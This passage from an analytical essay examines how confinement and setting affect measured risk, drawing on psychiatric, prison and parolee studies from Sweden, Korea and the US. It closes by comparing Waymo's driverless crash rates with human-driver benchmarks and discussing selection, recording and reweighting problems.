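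Fazel and colleagues then replaced the calendar year with the total number of nights that all psychiatric patients in Sweden spent in hospital. For every million fewer nights, the excess rose by 5.6% (2.6% to 8.4%). They report this as an association, which does not establish that the fall in nights caused the rise.

However, the number of nights fell steadily, by about 0.3 million a year (equivalent to closing 800 full beds annually), so it closely tracks the calendar year. If the decline had been perfectly even, the time trends alone would have made a rise of 1.1% a year appear as a rise of 3.7% per million fewer nights. The actual estimate is somewhat higher, but 3.7% lies well inside its interval. Anything else that declined steadily in Sweden over those decades would also have correlated with patients' violence. The share of adults who smoke, for example, would probably have shown a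 fairly strong correlation.

A shared trend is weak evidence of cause because it is effectively one observation, however many patients and years the data cover. Two quantities that each move in one direction for 37 years will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. A better test would be to check whether violence rose more in the Swedish counties that closed beds sooner. Harcourt's analysis has other problems, but its use of states allows this kind of comparison.

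If the link is causal, the number of beds could also affect more than one of the factors in a recorded rate. Fazel and colleagues counted time from diagnosis and do not describe subtracting time in hospital, so shorter stays alone would raise convictions. The mix of patients may also have changed. Until 2001 the register included only people who had been in hospital, and as beds grew scarce, hospitals may have reserved them for more disturbed or violent patients. The researchers found no significant difference in the odds of a bad outcome between patients diagnosed before and after 2001, when outpatients joined the register. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not rule out a gradual change before 2001.

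The study also leaves out most of the old asylum population, because it includes only people born in 1958 or later, the oldest of whom were 15 in 1973. Like the Victorian cohorts, they were mainly new patients who entered an already shrinking system.

### South Korea

South Korea kept its long-stay hospitals much longer than Sweden did. *Crimes by people with schizophrenia in Korea* (Kim, 2019) found that between 2012 and 2016, people with schizophrenia had about one-fifth of the general population's rate of recorded crime. It took the number of suspects from police statistics and the number of people with schizophrenia from national health insurance claims.

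The overall figure hides large differences between types of crime. The rates below are for 2016, when the gap had narrowed a little. The murder and arson rates are calculated from the paper's counts, because its published rates are rounded too much for such rare crimes.

| Crimes per 10,000 people, 2016 | People with schizophrenia | Everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crimes | 90.3 | 361.9 | 0.25 |
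| Fraud and similar crimes | 3.8 | 49.8 | 0.08 |
| Violence | 34.8 | 70.0 | 0.50 |
| Theft | 16.2 | 20.1 | 0.81 |
| Arson | 1.67 | 0.24 | 6.9 |
| Murder | 0.50 | 0.065 | 7.6 |

Most of the overall gap comes from fraud and a large category of "other crimes". People with schizophrenia stole nearly as often as other people. Kim reports that they committed murder at about five times the rate of others, but this figure seems to come from dividing rounded rates. The counts for all five years, 69 murders by people with schizophrenia and 1,772 by others, give a rate ratio of about 7.

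Long hospital stays may explain less of the low overall rate than they seem to, because the share of a patient's life spent in hospital also depends on how often they are admitted. The average stay was 166 days in 2016, and *How can a change in the operating system of the mental health* (2014) reports that 36.5% of psychiatric patients stayed for more than six months. Someone who is admitted for 166 days once every three years still spends 85% of the time outside hospital.

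The number of psychiatric beds roughly limits how much time in hospital could have lowered the crime rate of people with schizophrenia. The 2014 paper reports about 0.9 beds per 1,000 people, or about 45,000 nationally, while Kim counted about 255,000 people with schizophrenia in 2012. If they had filled every bed, 18% of them would have been in hospital on an average day. Counting only their time outside hospital would then raise their crime rate from 21% of everyone else's to 26%. With twice as many beds, it would still rise to only a third. Time in hospital could explain the whole difference in crime rates only if about four in five people with schizophrenia had been in hospital at any given time.

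Time in hospital therefore accounts for only a small part of the low rate, unless the hospitals held the patients most likely to offend, leaving a lower-risk group outside. That is quite possible, because violence often leads to admission.

The way police record schizophrenia may matter more. They classify a suspect as having the illness based on what he or his family tells them, sometimes with medical records. Kim worries mainly about suspects who fake the illness, which would make the rate too high. But when the crime is a minor theft, the suspect has little reason to mention his diagnosis and the officer has little reason to ask. If he says nothing, his theft counts towards the general population's figures. Kim checked the police figures against court judgments and found them close, with about 42 murders in the police data and 37 in which the court accepted that schizophrenia had played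 a part. But this check covers only murder, the crime that police and courts investigate most thoroughly. Missed diagnoses in minor cases could account for some of the contrast between the few ordinary crimes and the many murders recorded for people with schizophrenia.

Korea's revised Mental Health Act took effect in 2017 and made it harder to admit patients against their will and to prolong their stays. Kim and Park (a different Kim) found that admissions for psychotic disorders fell afterwards. *The impact of the Mental Health Act revision for deinstitutionalization in Korea* (Kim and Sohn, 2023) extended the crime figures to 2021.

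Kim and Sohn found no significant effect of the law using an interrupted time series, which tests whether the patients' figures departed from their earlier trend when the law changed. Their difference-in-differences analysis, however, showed that patients' total crime, violence and public-order offences had increased relative to those of the general population.

The two methods may disagree because rates of some crimes were already moving in opposite directions in the two groups before the law took effect. Between 2012 and 2016, recorded violence rose from 27.7 to 34.8 per 10,000 among people with schizophrenia and fell from 76.1 to 70.0 in the general population. Public-order offences also rose among patients and fell among everyone else. A difference-in-differences comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the law, so some of the increase it attributes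 to the law may be a continuation of the earlier trends. The time series analysis allows for the earlier trend, but with only ten years of figures it could easily miss a real effect.

Neither analysis suggests that the law increased murder, which the Korean public had feared most. But there are about 14 such murders a year, so a rise of a third, or four or five more deaths a year, could go undetected. By comparison, other people in Korea commit more than 300 murders a year.

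## Moving similar people into different settings

National figures don't show how the same people would have behaved in a different setting. Comparing people in secure settings with people outside doesn't isolate the effect of the setting either. Doctors and officials put people in locked wards and high-security prisons because they judge them dangerous, so any difference in later violence reflects that judgement as well as the setting.

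In an invented group of 100 patients, half have a 20% chance of committing a violent offence in the next year if doctors send them home, and the other half have a 4% chance. Doctors keep 50 patients in hospital and judge risk well, so 40 of those 50 come from the high-risk half. A hospital stay cuts each patient's risk by a quarter. Even so, 12.6% of the hospitalised patients go on to offend, compared with 7.2% of those sent home. Comparing these two rates would wrongly suggest that a hospital stay raises the risk by three-quarters.

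If doctors had sent the hospitalised patients home, 16.8% of them would have offended. With that figure, the difference splits into two parts:

**12.6% − 7.2% = (12.6% − 16.8%) + (16.8% − 7.2%)**

The first bracket is the effect of hospital on the patients who went there, a fall of 4.2 points. The second is the effect of selection, a gap of 9.6 points that would have existed anyway. Real records never contain the 16.8%, because it is the rate for the hospital patients if they had gone home instead. Researchers can adjust for age or past convictions, but a doctor also reacts to how a patient talks and behaves, and databases record little of that. To separate the two effects, researchers look for cases in which something other than a judgement of danger decided where people went.

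### The Baxstrom patients

Johnnie Baxstrom's prison sentence ended in 1961, but New York kept him in Dannemora, one of two maximum-security hospitals that its prison department ran for mentally ill offenders. In 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that the procedure for keeping him there denied him the equal protection of the laws. New York then had to transfer everyone in his position, almost a thousand people, to ordinary mental hospitals, including patients whom its psychiatrists considered too dangerous for such hospitals.

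*Operation Baxstrom After One Year* reports that 969 patients moved between March and August 1966. A year later, the civil hospitals had released more than 200 of them, many of the others lived on open wards, and doctors had certified only seven as too dangerous to stay. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) reports that after four years about half were still in civil hospitals, 27% were living in the community, 14% had died, and 3% were in a prison or a hospital for the criminally insane. Between 1966 and 1970, only 26 of 967 patients returned to a hospital for the criminally insane.

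A return is a poor measure of violence, because it happens only if staff or a court decide to send the patient back. Researchers who looked for assaults found that about a fifth of the patients had attacked someone during the four years, in hospital or outside. That is several times the figure for returns, though still a minority of a group whom psychiatrists had held in maximum security. Many patients also had little time at liberty, and about half never left the civil hospitals for the community.

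The usual objection to the Baxstrom evidence is that the patients were old for violent offenders. Their average age was about 47 when they moved, because many had stayed in maximum security long after their sentences ended. Violence falls steeply with age, so their record may be a poor guide to how men of 25 would behave. *Follow-Up on Baxstrom Patients Returned to Hospitals for the Criminally Insane* (1973) found that the 26 patients who went back tended to be younger and to have more serious criminal records, though no factor distinguished them significantly from the rest. With only 26 people, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance.

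A follow-up of 98 patients released from hospitals into the community supports the objection. Fourteen of them behaved violently enough to be arrested or returned to hospital. Eleven of the fourteen were among the 36 patients who were under 50 and had serious criminal histories, a rate of 31%, compared with 5% for the other 62. The psychiatrists were therefore wrong about the group as a whole, but a younger group with similar records might have given them more support. Even so, locking up all 36 to stop those 11 would also have detained 25 people who did nothing violent.

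The transfer also had no comparison group. Because all the patients moved, nobody knows how many assaults they would have committed if they had stayed. They might have been just as peaceful in maximum security by then, or the civil hospitals may have calmed them.

### Comparing strict and lenient doctors

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025), a study of emergency psychiatric holds, comes much closer to having a proper comparison group. It uses records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a single emergency doctor decides whether to hospitalise someone against their will, based on whether mental illness makes them a danger to themselves or others. A hospital can then hold the person for up to five days, or longer with a court's approval. Relatives start about half of these cases and the police start 22.5%.

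The study covers 16,630 evaluations by 424 doctors at 14 hospitals between June 2014 and the end of 2023. Doctors hospitalised 78% of the patients overall, but the share ranged from 64% for a doctor at the 5th percentile to 93% for one at the 95th. A patient usually sees whichever doctor is free next, and the evaluation has to take place within two hours of arrival, which leaves little time to choose between doctors. Whether a borderline patient is hospitalised therefore depends partly on which doctor happens to be free.

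Economists call a source of luck like this an instrument. It has to change which setting people enter, without being connected to their later behaviour in any other way. The researchers used it as follows:

1. They grouped patients who came to the same hospital in the same month and at the same time of day, because any of these patients could have met any of the doctors on duty.
2. For each patient, they worked out how often the doctor hospitalised *other* patients, relative to colleagues in the same group. Leaving out the patient's own case stops it from affecting the measure of the doctor's strictness.
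3. They checked how much strictness matters. Seeing a doctor who was 10 percentage points stricter raised a patient's chance of hospitalisation by 8.3 points.
4. They measured how strictness affected what happened later. A doctor who was 10 points stricter raised the chance of a violent crime charge within three months by about 0.21 points.
5. They divided the second effect by the first. Since 0.21 / 8.3 is about 0.025, each additional hospitalisation raised the chance of a charge by about 2.5 points, or 2.6 before rounding.

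Imagine that a lenient doctor and a strict doctor each see 1,000 similar patients. The lenient doctor hospitalises 640 and the strict one 930, so only 290 patients get a different decision. If the strict doctor's patients later have 7.5 more violent charges between them, those charges must come from the 290, and 7.5 / 290 is 2.6%. (The paper's text mistakenly attributes the whole 2.6 points to a 10-point difference in strictness, but its results table agrees with the calculation here.)

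| Outcome within three months | Judgement-call patients if released | Increase if hospitalised | 95% confidence interval for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime charge | 3.3% | 2.6 points | 0.4 to 4.8 points |
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 1.0 point | 0.2 to 1.8 points |

The intervals follow from the paper's standard errors. Hospitalisation nearly doubled both risks on the central estimates, but the true increases could be anywhere from small to more than a doubling. A raw comparison of hospitalised and released patients found no significant difference in either outcome, which would have suggested that hospitalisation had no effect.

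### The dispute over the method

The calculation assumes that within each group of patients, chance decides who sees which doctor, and that the doctor affects later events only through the decision to hospitalise. The writer deBoer, who credits forced treatment with saving his own life, rejects both assumptions in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky* and calls for a retraction. Welle, chief data scientist at the county's human services department, replies to him in *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, an interview with the psychiatrist Aftab.

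DeBoer questions whether chance decides which doctor a patient sees. He points out that hospitals sometimes choose a doctor deliberately, for instance for children, elderly people and regular visitors, but the study had already excluded these groups by using only first evaluations of people aged 18 to 64. He also suspects informal sorting, such as a doctor taking a lunch break to avoid a certain patient. A commenter under his article, who works in an emergency department elsewhere, says some older male doctors there ask for psychiatric cases and some younger women avoid them. Such sorting would bias the results only if strict and lenient doctors ended up with different kinds of psychiatric patients.

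Welle replies that the data show no sign of this. The researchers found that patients' characteristics, including the reason for referral, earlier criminal charges and earlier emergency visits, strongly predicted who went to hospital but did not predict how strict a doctor they saw (p = 0.25). deBoer is right that this test cannot cover unrecorded symptoms. But for those symptoms to affect the result, strict doctors would have to receive sicker patients without also receiving noticeably more who had attempted suicide or been in trouble with the police, which seems unlikely.

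Working hours are a slightly greater source of doubt. The study's groups combine all the days in a month, so Saturday nights are treated the same as Tuesday nights. If stricter doctors worked more Saturdays, and Saturday's patients were more often drunk, the estimated effect of hospital would include some of the effect of drink. The researchers could check this by comparing patients who arrived on the same day of the week.

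The second assumption is harder to defend because, as deBoer says, doctors also give advice, make referrals and write notes that influence later care. Emanuel and colleagues partly answer this by noting that a different team treats patients on the ward. Among hospitalised patients, the emergency doctor's strictness also did not predict whether a court extended the stay. For patients who go home, however, the emergency doctor may be the last clinician they see for weeks. If lenient doctors are also better at calming people down and talking to their families, their patients will do better for that reason, and the study will wrongly attribute the difference to hospitalisation. Welle's interview does not address this possibility. In the paper, hospitalised patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, used slightly more outpatient care afterwards, though the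 difference was not statistically significant. Better referrals by lenient doctors therefore probably do not explain the result, though better conversations with patients and their families might.

deBoer's other main objection rests on a misunderstanding. He notes that serious mental illness was much more common among hospitalised patients than among released ones, and argues that sicker people would have done worse anyway. The paper's figures are 45% and 29%, among patients with the relevant medical records. This would be a serious flaw in a raw comparison, but the study compares patients of strict doctors with patients of lenient doctors, and both groups include hospitalised and released people. Nor can he explain the result by the fact that everyone in the study was already in crisis, since that was true of both doctors' patients. It only limits the kinds of people to whom the result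 applies.

He has a better point about doctors who differ in which patients they hospitalise, not just how many. The method requires that strict doctors generally hospitalise the people whom lenient doctors would, plus some others. Suppose a strict doctor hospitalises 30 patients whom a lenient one would release, but releases 10 whom the lenient one would keep. Hospital makes no difference to the 30, but would have prevented two violent charges among the 10. The strict doctor then has 20 more hospitalisations and two more charges, so the method would estimate that hospital raises the risk by 10 percentage points, even though it harmed nobody. Emanuel and colleagues checked for this and found that doctors who were strict with one type of patient tended to be strict with others. They also measured strictness separately for patients referred as a danger to others and those referred for other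 reasons, and got similar results. Doctors surely still differ somewhat in whom they choose, but those differences would have to be large and closely related to violence to reverse the finding.

Finally, deBoer argues that the outcomes are too rare, since about 1% of the patients died by suicide or overdose within three months and about 3% were charged with a violent crime. Welle replies that the results would not have been statistically significant if the sample were too small. This only partly answers the objection, because significant estimates from noisy data tend to be exaggerated. The evidence that hospitalisation did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it doubled the risk.

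### Why clear-cut cases drop out

In the example of the strict and lenient doctors with 1,000 patients each, if the doctors differ only in strictness, 640 of each doctor's patients would go to hospital with either doctor and 70 would go home with either. If hospital halved violence among the 640, offences would fall by the same number for both doctors, and the difference in offences between their patients would not change. The method therefore gives no information about how hospital affects people whom every doctor would hospitalise.

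The researchers estimate that about 43% of evaluated patients were judgement calls. The paper calls this figure a bound because doctors can disagree in more complicated ways. The researchers can't identify these patients individually, but they can estimate their average characteristics. About 34% had an earlier criminal charge, compared with 22% of everyone evaluated, and 51% had visited an emergency department, compared with 30%. They were somewhat less likely than the others to have a serious mental illness.

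Welle says hospital may be quite helpful in clear-cut cases. That would fit the raw comparison, where benefits to some patients could have offset harm to others. In *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”*, the researchers warn against concluding that all involuntary hospitalisations do more harm than good, though they think the county overuses them. deBoer complains that many readers ignored this limit on the findings, and criticises Aftab for a headline claiming that the paper "upends our understanding of psychiatric holds".

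Which patients count as judgement calls also depends on local habits. In 2012 a mentally ill man shot two people dead and injured seven at a psychiatric hospital in Pittsburgh, and Emanuel and colleagues believe that this made doctors there more cautious. In a county that hospitalised only 40% of people after an evaluation, borderline patients would probably be sicker than Pittsburgh's, and hospital might help them. A law requiring Pittsburgh's doctors to hospitalise almost everyone would affect people whom even the strict doctors now send home. We cannot predict from the study what would happen to them either.

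### What the extra charges mean

A charge is a recorded incident, so time at liberty and recording could affect this result too. Hospitalised patients had fewer days outside hospital in which to offend. The county's Medicaid bills suggest a typical stay of 12.5 days, about a seventh of the three-month follow-up. If patients could not be charged during their stay, the ratio of the two risks rises from about 1.8 to 2.1 when measured per day at liberty. This correction is rough because the records do not include release dates, as the researchers told a reader of *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a summary on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

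Patients can also face charges for attacking staff. At the American hospital described earlier, staff pressed charges about 0.3 times per hundred admissions. If wards in Allegheny County were similar, such charges would account for only about a tenth of the extra 2.6 per hundred.

The same behaviour can also count as a symptom or a crime, depending on what the doctor decides. If a man threatens to kill his neighbour, the police may take no further action if a doctor hospitalises him, but charge him if the doctor sends him home. This would make hospital look better than it is, and it may be why the study found no effect on violent charges among patients whom the police had brought in. Hospital could also look worse than it is, because relatives who have seen a man taken there may be quicker to call the police next time. When Emanuel and colleagues estimated the cost of the extra charges, they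 cautiously assumed that only half reflected real violent crimes. These problems affect the finding on deaths less, since a medical examiner investigates suspected suicides and overdoses whether or not anyone calls the police.

Part of the harm may come from the way a hospital stay disrupts a patient's life outside. Judgement-call patients earned $1,128 less in the quarter after hospitalisation than they otherwise would have. Hospitalisation also raised shelter use in the first month by 1.5 percentage points among those who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year, though the evidence for this is weaker. Someone who loses his job and his room because of a hospital stay returns to a different setting from the one he left. The study measures the combined effect of the stay and that change, so it cannot show whether the ward itself made anyone more violent.

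### Prison security levels

Prison officials face the same problem when they compare high-security prisons with open ones, because they send the men they expect to cause trouble to the stricter prisons. California once took about 560 men whose scores on a standard risk assessment would normally have put them in a Level III prison, which has cells and armed guards, and randomly assigned some of them to Level I, the lowest security level.

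Camp and Gaes (2005), in *Criminogenic Effects of the Prison Environment on Inmate Behavior*, found that men whose risk scores suggested they needed a stricter, Level III prison were about as likely to break prison rules there as in a more open prison. This finding is less certain because it relies on recorded offences. If Level III guards noticed more of what went on, equal numbers of recorded offences would mean that the men there actually misbehaved less.

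In *Unintended Consequences* (2009), Gaes and Camp followed the same men after release and report that those assigned to Level III returned to prison at a rate 31% higher than those assigned to Level I. Recording is less of a problem here because both groups were under the same parole system. Some returns were probably for breaking parole rules, but supervision could explain the gap only if parole officers watched the Level III men more closely. These men may have met more committed criminals in the stricter prison, or the Level III label may have damaged their prospects. The lottery can't be used to separate these explanations because it changed everything about the men's surroundings at once.

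Lotteries are rare, but many prison systems assign people by score, which allows a comparison that economists call a regression discontinuity. Suppose prisoners with 6 points or fewer go to minimum security and those with 7 or more go somewhere stricter, and that rearrest rates are 30%, 31% and 32% for prisoners with 4, 5 and 6 points. If the pattern continued, the rate at 7 points would be 33%. If it is 39% instead, the extra 6 percentage points probably come from the stricter prison, because a prisoner with 7 points is otherwise much like one with 6.

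Chen and Shapiro (2007), in *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?*, applied this method to American federal prisoners near the boundary between minimum security and the next level. Prisoners just above the boundary were no less likely to reoffend after release than those just below it, and the estimates leaned towards more reoffending. The sample was small, so the result is better evidence against a large deterrent effect than for a harmful one. It also provides no evidence about prisoners with the highest scores, who are far from the boundary and whom no official would consider for an open prison.

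### Parolees displaced by Hurricane Katrina

People leaving prison usually go back to the neighbourhood where they got into trouble. Those who move elsewhere may be the ones who most want to change, so comparing them with those who return mixes the effects of neighbourhood and motivation. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina destroyed so much housing around New Orleans that many parolees could not go home even if they wanted to.

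Kirk (2009), in *A Natural Experiment on Residential Change and Recidivism*, used the storm as an instrument, as Emanuel and colleagues used strict doctors. The storm increased the share of parolees who settled in a different parish, Louisiana's equivalent of a county. Kirk estimated that moving lowered the chance of returning to prison within a year by about 15 percentage points. This large effect suggests that a change of neighbourhood can reduce offending even if the person has not changed. It also strengthens the earlier doubt about matching patients to their neighbours in the Victorian study.

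The weak point is again the assumption that the instrument had no other effect. A doctor's strictness changes little apart from the decision to hospitalise, but the hurricane also scattered parolees' old friends and customers, created building jobs, and disrupted the police, courts and parole offices that decide who goes back to prison. Researchers can allow for some of this by comparing the affected parishes with others, but they cannot observe New Orleans in the same years without the storm. The 15-point result is therefore less reliable than a similar result from a lottery would be.

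### What each comparison holds fixed

| Design | How it deals with selection | What may still distort the comparison | Whose risk it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxstrom transfers | A court moved everyone, whatever doctors thought | No similar group stayed behind | Mostly middle-aged patients after long confinement |
| Strict and lenient doctors | Luck decides which doctor a patient sees | Other differences between strict and lenient doctors | First-time patients aged 18–64 about whom doctors disagree |
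| California prison lottery | Chance assigns similar men to different prisons | Guards may notice more in one prison than in the other | Men whose scores called for Level III |
| Federal score boundary | Prisoners on each side have nearly equal scores | Officials can depart from the score | Prisoners close to minimum security |
| Hurricane Katrina | Storm damage forces some parolees to move | Changes in policing, jobs and social ties | Parolees who moved only because of the storm |

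These studies also measure risk at different times. The Baxstrom figures, the California misconduct figures and Kirk's estimate come from people who were still in the new setting, so they combine any change in conduct with differences in opportunity and recording between settings. The Allegheny study and the two studies of released prisoners mostly measure what people did after they had returned to the community. They come closer to comparing underlying risk in one reference setting and testing whether an earlier setting changed it. A high-security prison could reduce a man's violence while he is held there and increase it after he leaves, so judging the prison's effect requires looking at both periods.

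The best evidence for a decision therefore depends on whom the decision would move. If Allegheny County told its strictest doctors to release a few more people, the study of judgement calls would be a good guide to what would happen. If a court emptied every locked ward in the county, the result would depend mostly on the patients whom all the doctors now hospitalise. The Baxstrom transfers are the only case here in which a large group was moved all at once despite psychiatrists' agreement that they were dangerous, and most of them were already middle-aged.

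## Self-driving cars compared with human drivers on the same roads

A company chooses the city, roads and hours in which its driverless cars operate, so a low crash rate could mean that the cars drive well or that the company picked easy conditions. But driverless cars are easier to study than most other AI systems, because their odometers measure their exposure to crashes. Researchers can divide crashes by miles driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers on the same roads.

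Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and it publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. The crash data come from a federal database of reports that companies must file. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required them to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021, under its Standing General Order. Lists of AI incidents compiled from press stories do not rely on mandatory reports.

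### Building a human benchmark

The apparent safety advantage of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, disappeared when the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted crash rates for road type and drivers' ages. Tesla had published crash rates for cars using Autopilot that were well below the rates for cars without it, but people used Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

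Suppose cars crash once per million miles on freeways and 2.3 times per million miles on other streets, with or without driver assistance. If drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on freeways but only 30% of their unassisted miles, the assisted rate is 1.13 crashes per million miles and the unassisted rate is 1.91. The system looks 41% safer even though it makes no difference on either kind of road.

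A human benchmark is meant to prevent this. It is the crash rate of people driving similar vehicles on the same kinds of road, in the same places and at the same hours. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, explain how Waymo builds one. They took police records of passenger vehicles that crashed on surface streets (roads other than freeways) in three counties where Waymo operates, and official estimates of how far people drove there. They divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and worked out the human crash rate in each. Then they averaged the cells, giving each one a weight equal to *Waymo's* mileage there:

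**benchmark = Σ m_s × λ_s / Σ m_s**

Here *m_s* is the number of miles Waymo drove in cell *s*, and *λ_s* is the human crash rate in that cell.

In a hypothetical city, human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. They do 20% of their driving downtown, so their average is 2.8. A robotaxi company does 70% of its driving downtown and has 3 crashes per million miles. Its crash rate is 7% higher than the human average, but 38% lower than the 4.8 crashes per million miles that human drivers would have if they split their miles between downtown and the suburbs as the company does.

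The real adjustments were smaller. Depending on the severity of the crashes counted, reweighting raised the human crash rate by 10–47% in San Francisco and 12–20% in the Phoenix area, and its effect in Los Angeles ranged from −7% to +34%.

The benchmark estimates how human drivers would have fared on the miles Waymo drove. A government considering replacing every car in a county would want to know how Waymo would fare on the miles everyone else drives, and reweighting cannot estimate this for places where Waymo has never driven.

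### Waymo's own results

In 2025 Waymo's researchers published a comparison with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. They used the reweighted benchmark and divided crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026).

Waymo's safety pages cover 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. By the company's own figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than expected from the benchmark (841 fewer), 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

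| Crashes with any reported injury, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate varies less than twofold between cities, while the benchmark varies more than threefold. The percentages in the last column therefore depend more on how dangerous human driving is in each city than on how Waymo's cars perform. San Francisco has 30% of the miles but 54% of the crashes the benchmark predicts. Leaving out San Francisco would reduce the overall difference from 82% to 73%, though Waymo's rate would stay at 0.67.

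### Matching the hour

That benchmark still averages over the whole day, because the public mileage data are annual. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues added hourly traffic volumes from the data company Inrix. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. People do only 1.5% of their driving in those hours, so the higher rates have little effect on the overall average. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), its fleet drives four times as large a share of its miles overnight as human drivers do.

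People who drove in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo would have crash rates 1.41 to 1.71 times those of the whole population. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 82% lower than that benchmark (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%). It would have been between 69% and 75% lower than the population average, so adjusting for place and time adds roughly 10 percentage points to an already large difference.

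Matching the hour may not always be right. Late-night streets are dangerous partly because they are dark, which affects any car, and partly because some people drive home drunk or half asleep. An hour-matched benchmark includes those drivers, which is right if a passenger would otherwise have driven home drunk, but makes the benchmark too easy to beat if she would have called a taxi with a sober driver. Waymo would need crash and mileage figures for taxis and human ride-hailing to settle this, and it says that no public source has them for the full range of crash severities.

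### Crashes that a driver would have reported

Companies and human drivers also differ in which crashes they report. Until 2025 the federal order required companies to report any physical contact, however slight. Human drivers usually have to tell the police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds about $1,000, and many don't even then. About half of all American crashes, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. In the terms used for psychiatric patients, the recording probability is close to 1 for Waymo and much lower for human drivers.

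Waymo assumes that police miss 32% of injury crashes, so it multiplies the recorded number for human drivers by about 1.47. Without that correction, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so any unreported human crashes of those kinds make Waymo look slightly worse than it should.

The company can also change its definitions. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over Waymo's 7.14 million driverless miles up to October 2023. A later version gave 0.6 for the same miles, a difference of only about one crash. Waymo (2025) said in the release notes for a January 2025 update that it had begun to include injuries of unknown severity, after reviewing cases by hand instead of relying on one field in the federal form.

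Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, took the opposite approach and narrowed the companies' crashes to those that a person would have reported. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. They began with 977 separate incidents that companies had reported from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, happened under manual control or involved no real crash, along with two that lacked descriptions. That left 736. They then read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash, ignoring damage to expensive sensors and the publicity that comes with a company's name on the car. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 crashes (22%).

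Excluding crashes that don't meet the reporting standard reverses the result. Of the 736 crashes, 372 involved Waymo cars with no driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% higher than the rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Only 64 of the 372 met the reporting standard, which gives a rate of 1.28, 68% lower than the human rate (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

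This conclusion deserves suspicion because it depends so heavily on three people's judgement of which crashes were reportable, but they would have had to be very wrong to change it. They judged 17% of the 372 crashes reportable. For Waymo to do only as well as human drivers, the true figure would have to be 55%, or about 203 crashes.

There is some evidence that Teoh and colleagues excluded too many crashes. The federal records show police involvement in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of those they excluded. They infer that their count is, if anything, too high. But they excluded so many crashes that 16% is about 92, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, more than the 159 they counted. If the same shares apply to Waymo's driverless cars, counting crashes with police involvement would give about 83 instead of 64, and Waymo's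 rate would be 59% lower than the human rate. Police may take more interest in a minor bump when one of the cars has nobody in it, so 59% probably understates the difference.

The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model apply a similar standard to a larger set of reports, and the model marked as not reportable 240 of the 512 crashes whose reports named a police agency. Almost none of those 240 descriptions mentioned the police. Jang therefore treats the share of reportable crashes as a minimum. IIHS is independent of Waymo, but its result still depends on Waymo's mileage data and crash accounts.

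### How the choice of cities moves the average

The IIHS result varies a great deal between cities. The differences below come from the rates in the paper.

| | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Reportable crashes | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −81% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −76% |
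| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −77% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% | No Waymo injury crashes |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −81% |

Waymo's rate in Austin is based on two crashes. With one fewer, it would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 4% higher.

The overall human rate of 4.06 is weighted by how much people drive in each city. San Francisco has 12% of the human miles but 32% of Waymo's. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles gives 3.84 and lowers the overall difference from 68% to 67%. The change is small because Waymo also drives disproportionately in Phoenix, where the human rate is highest, and the two imbalances nearly cancel out.

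They may not cancel in future. If Waymo did three-quarters of its driving in Phoenix and the rest in San Francisco, and every rate stayed as in the table, its crash rate would be 70% lower than that of human drivers with the same mix of miles. If the shares were reversed, it would be 51% lower. This is a composition effect in miles instead of people, and a newspaper could report a shift from the first mix to the second as a decline in safety, although no car had driven differently.

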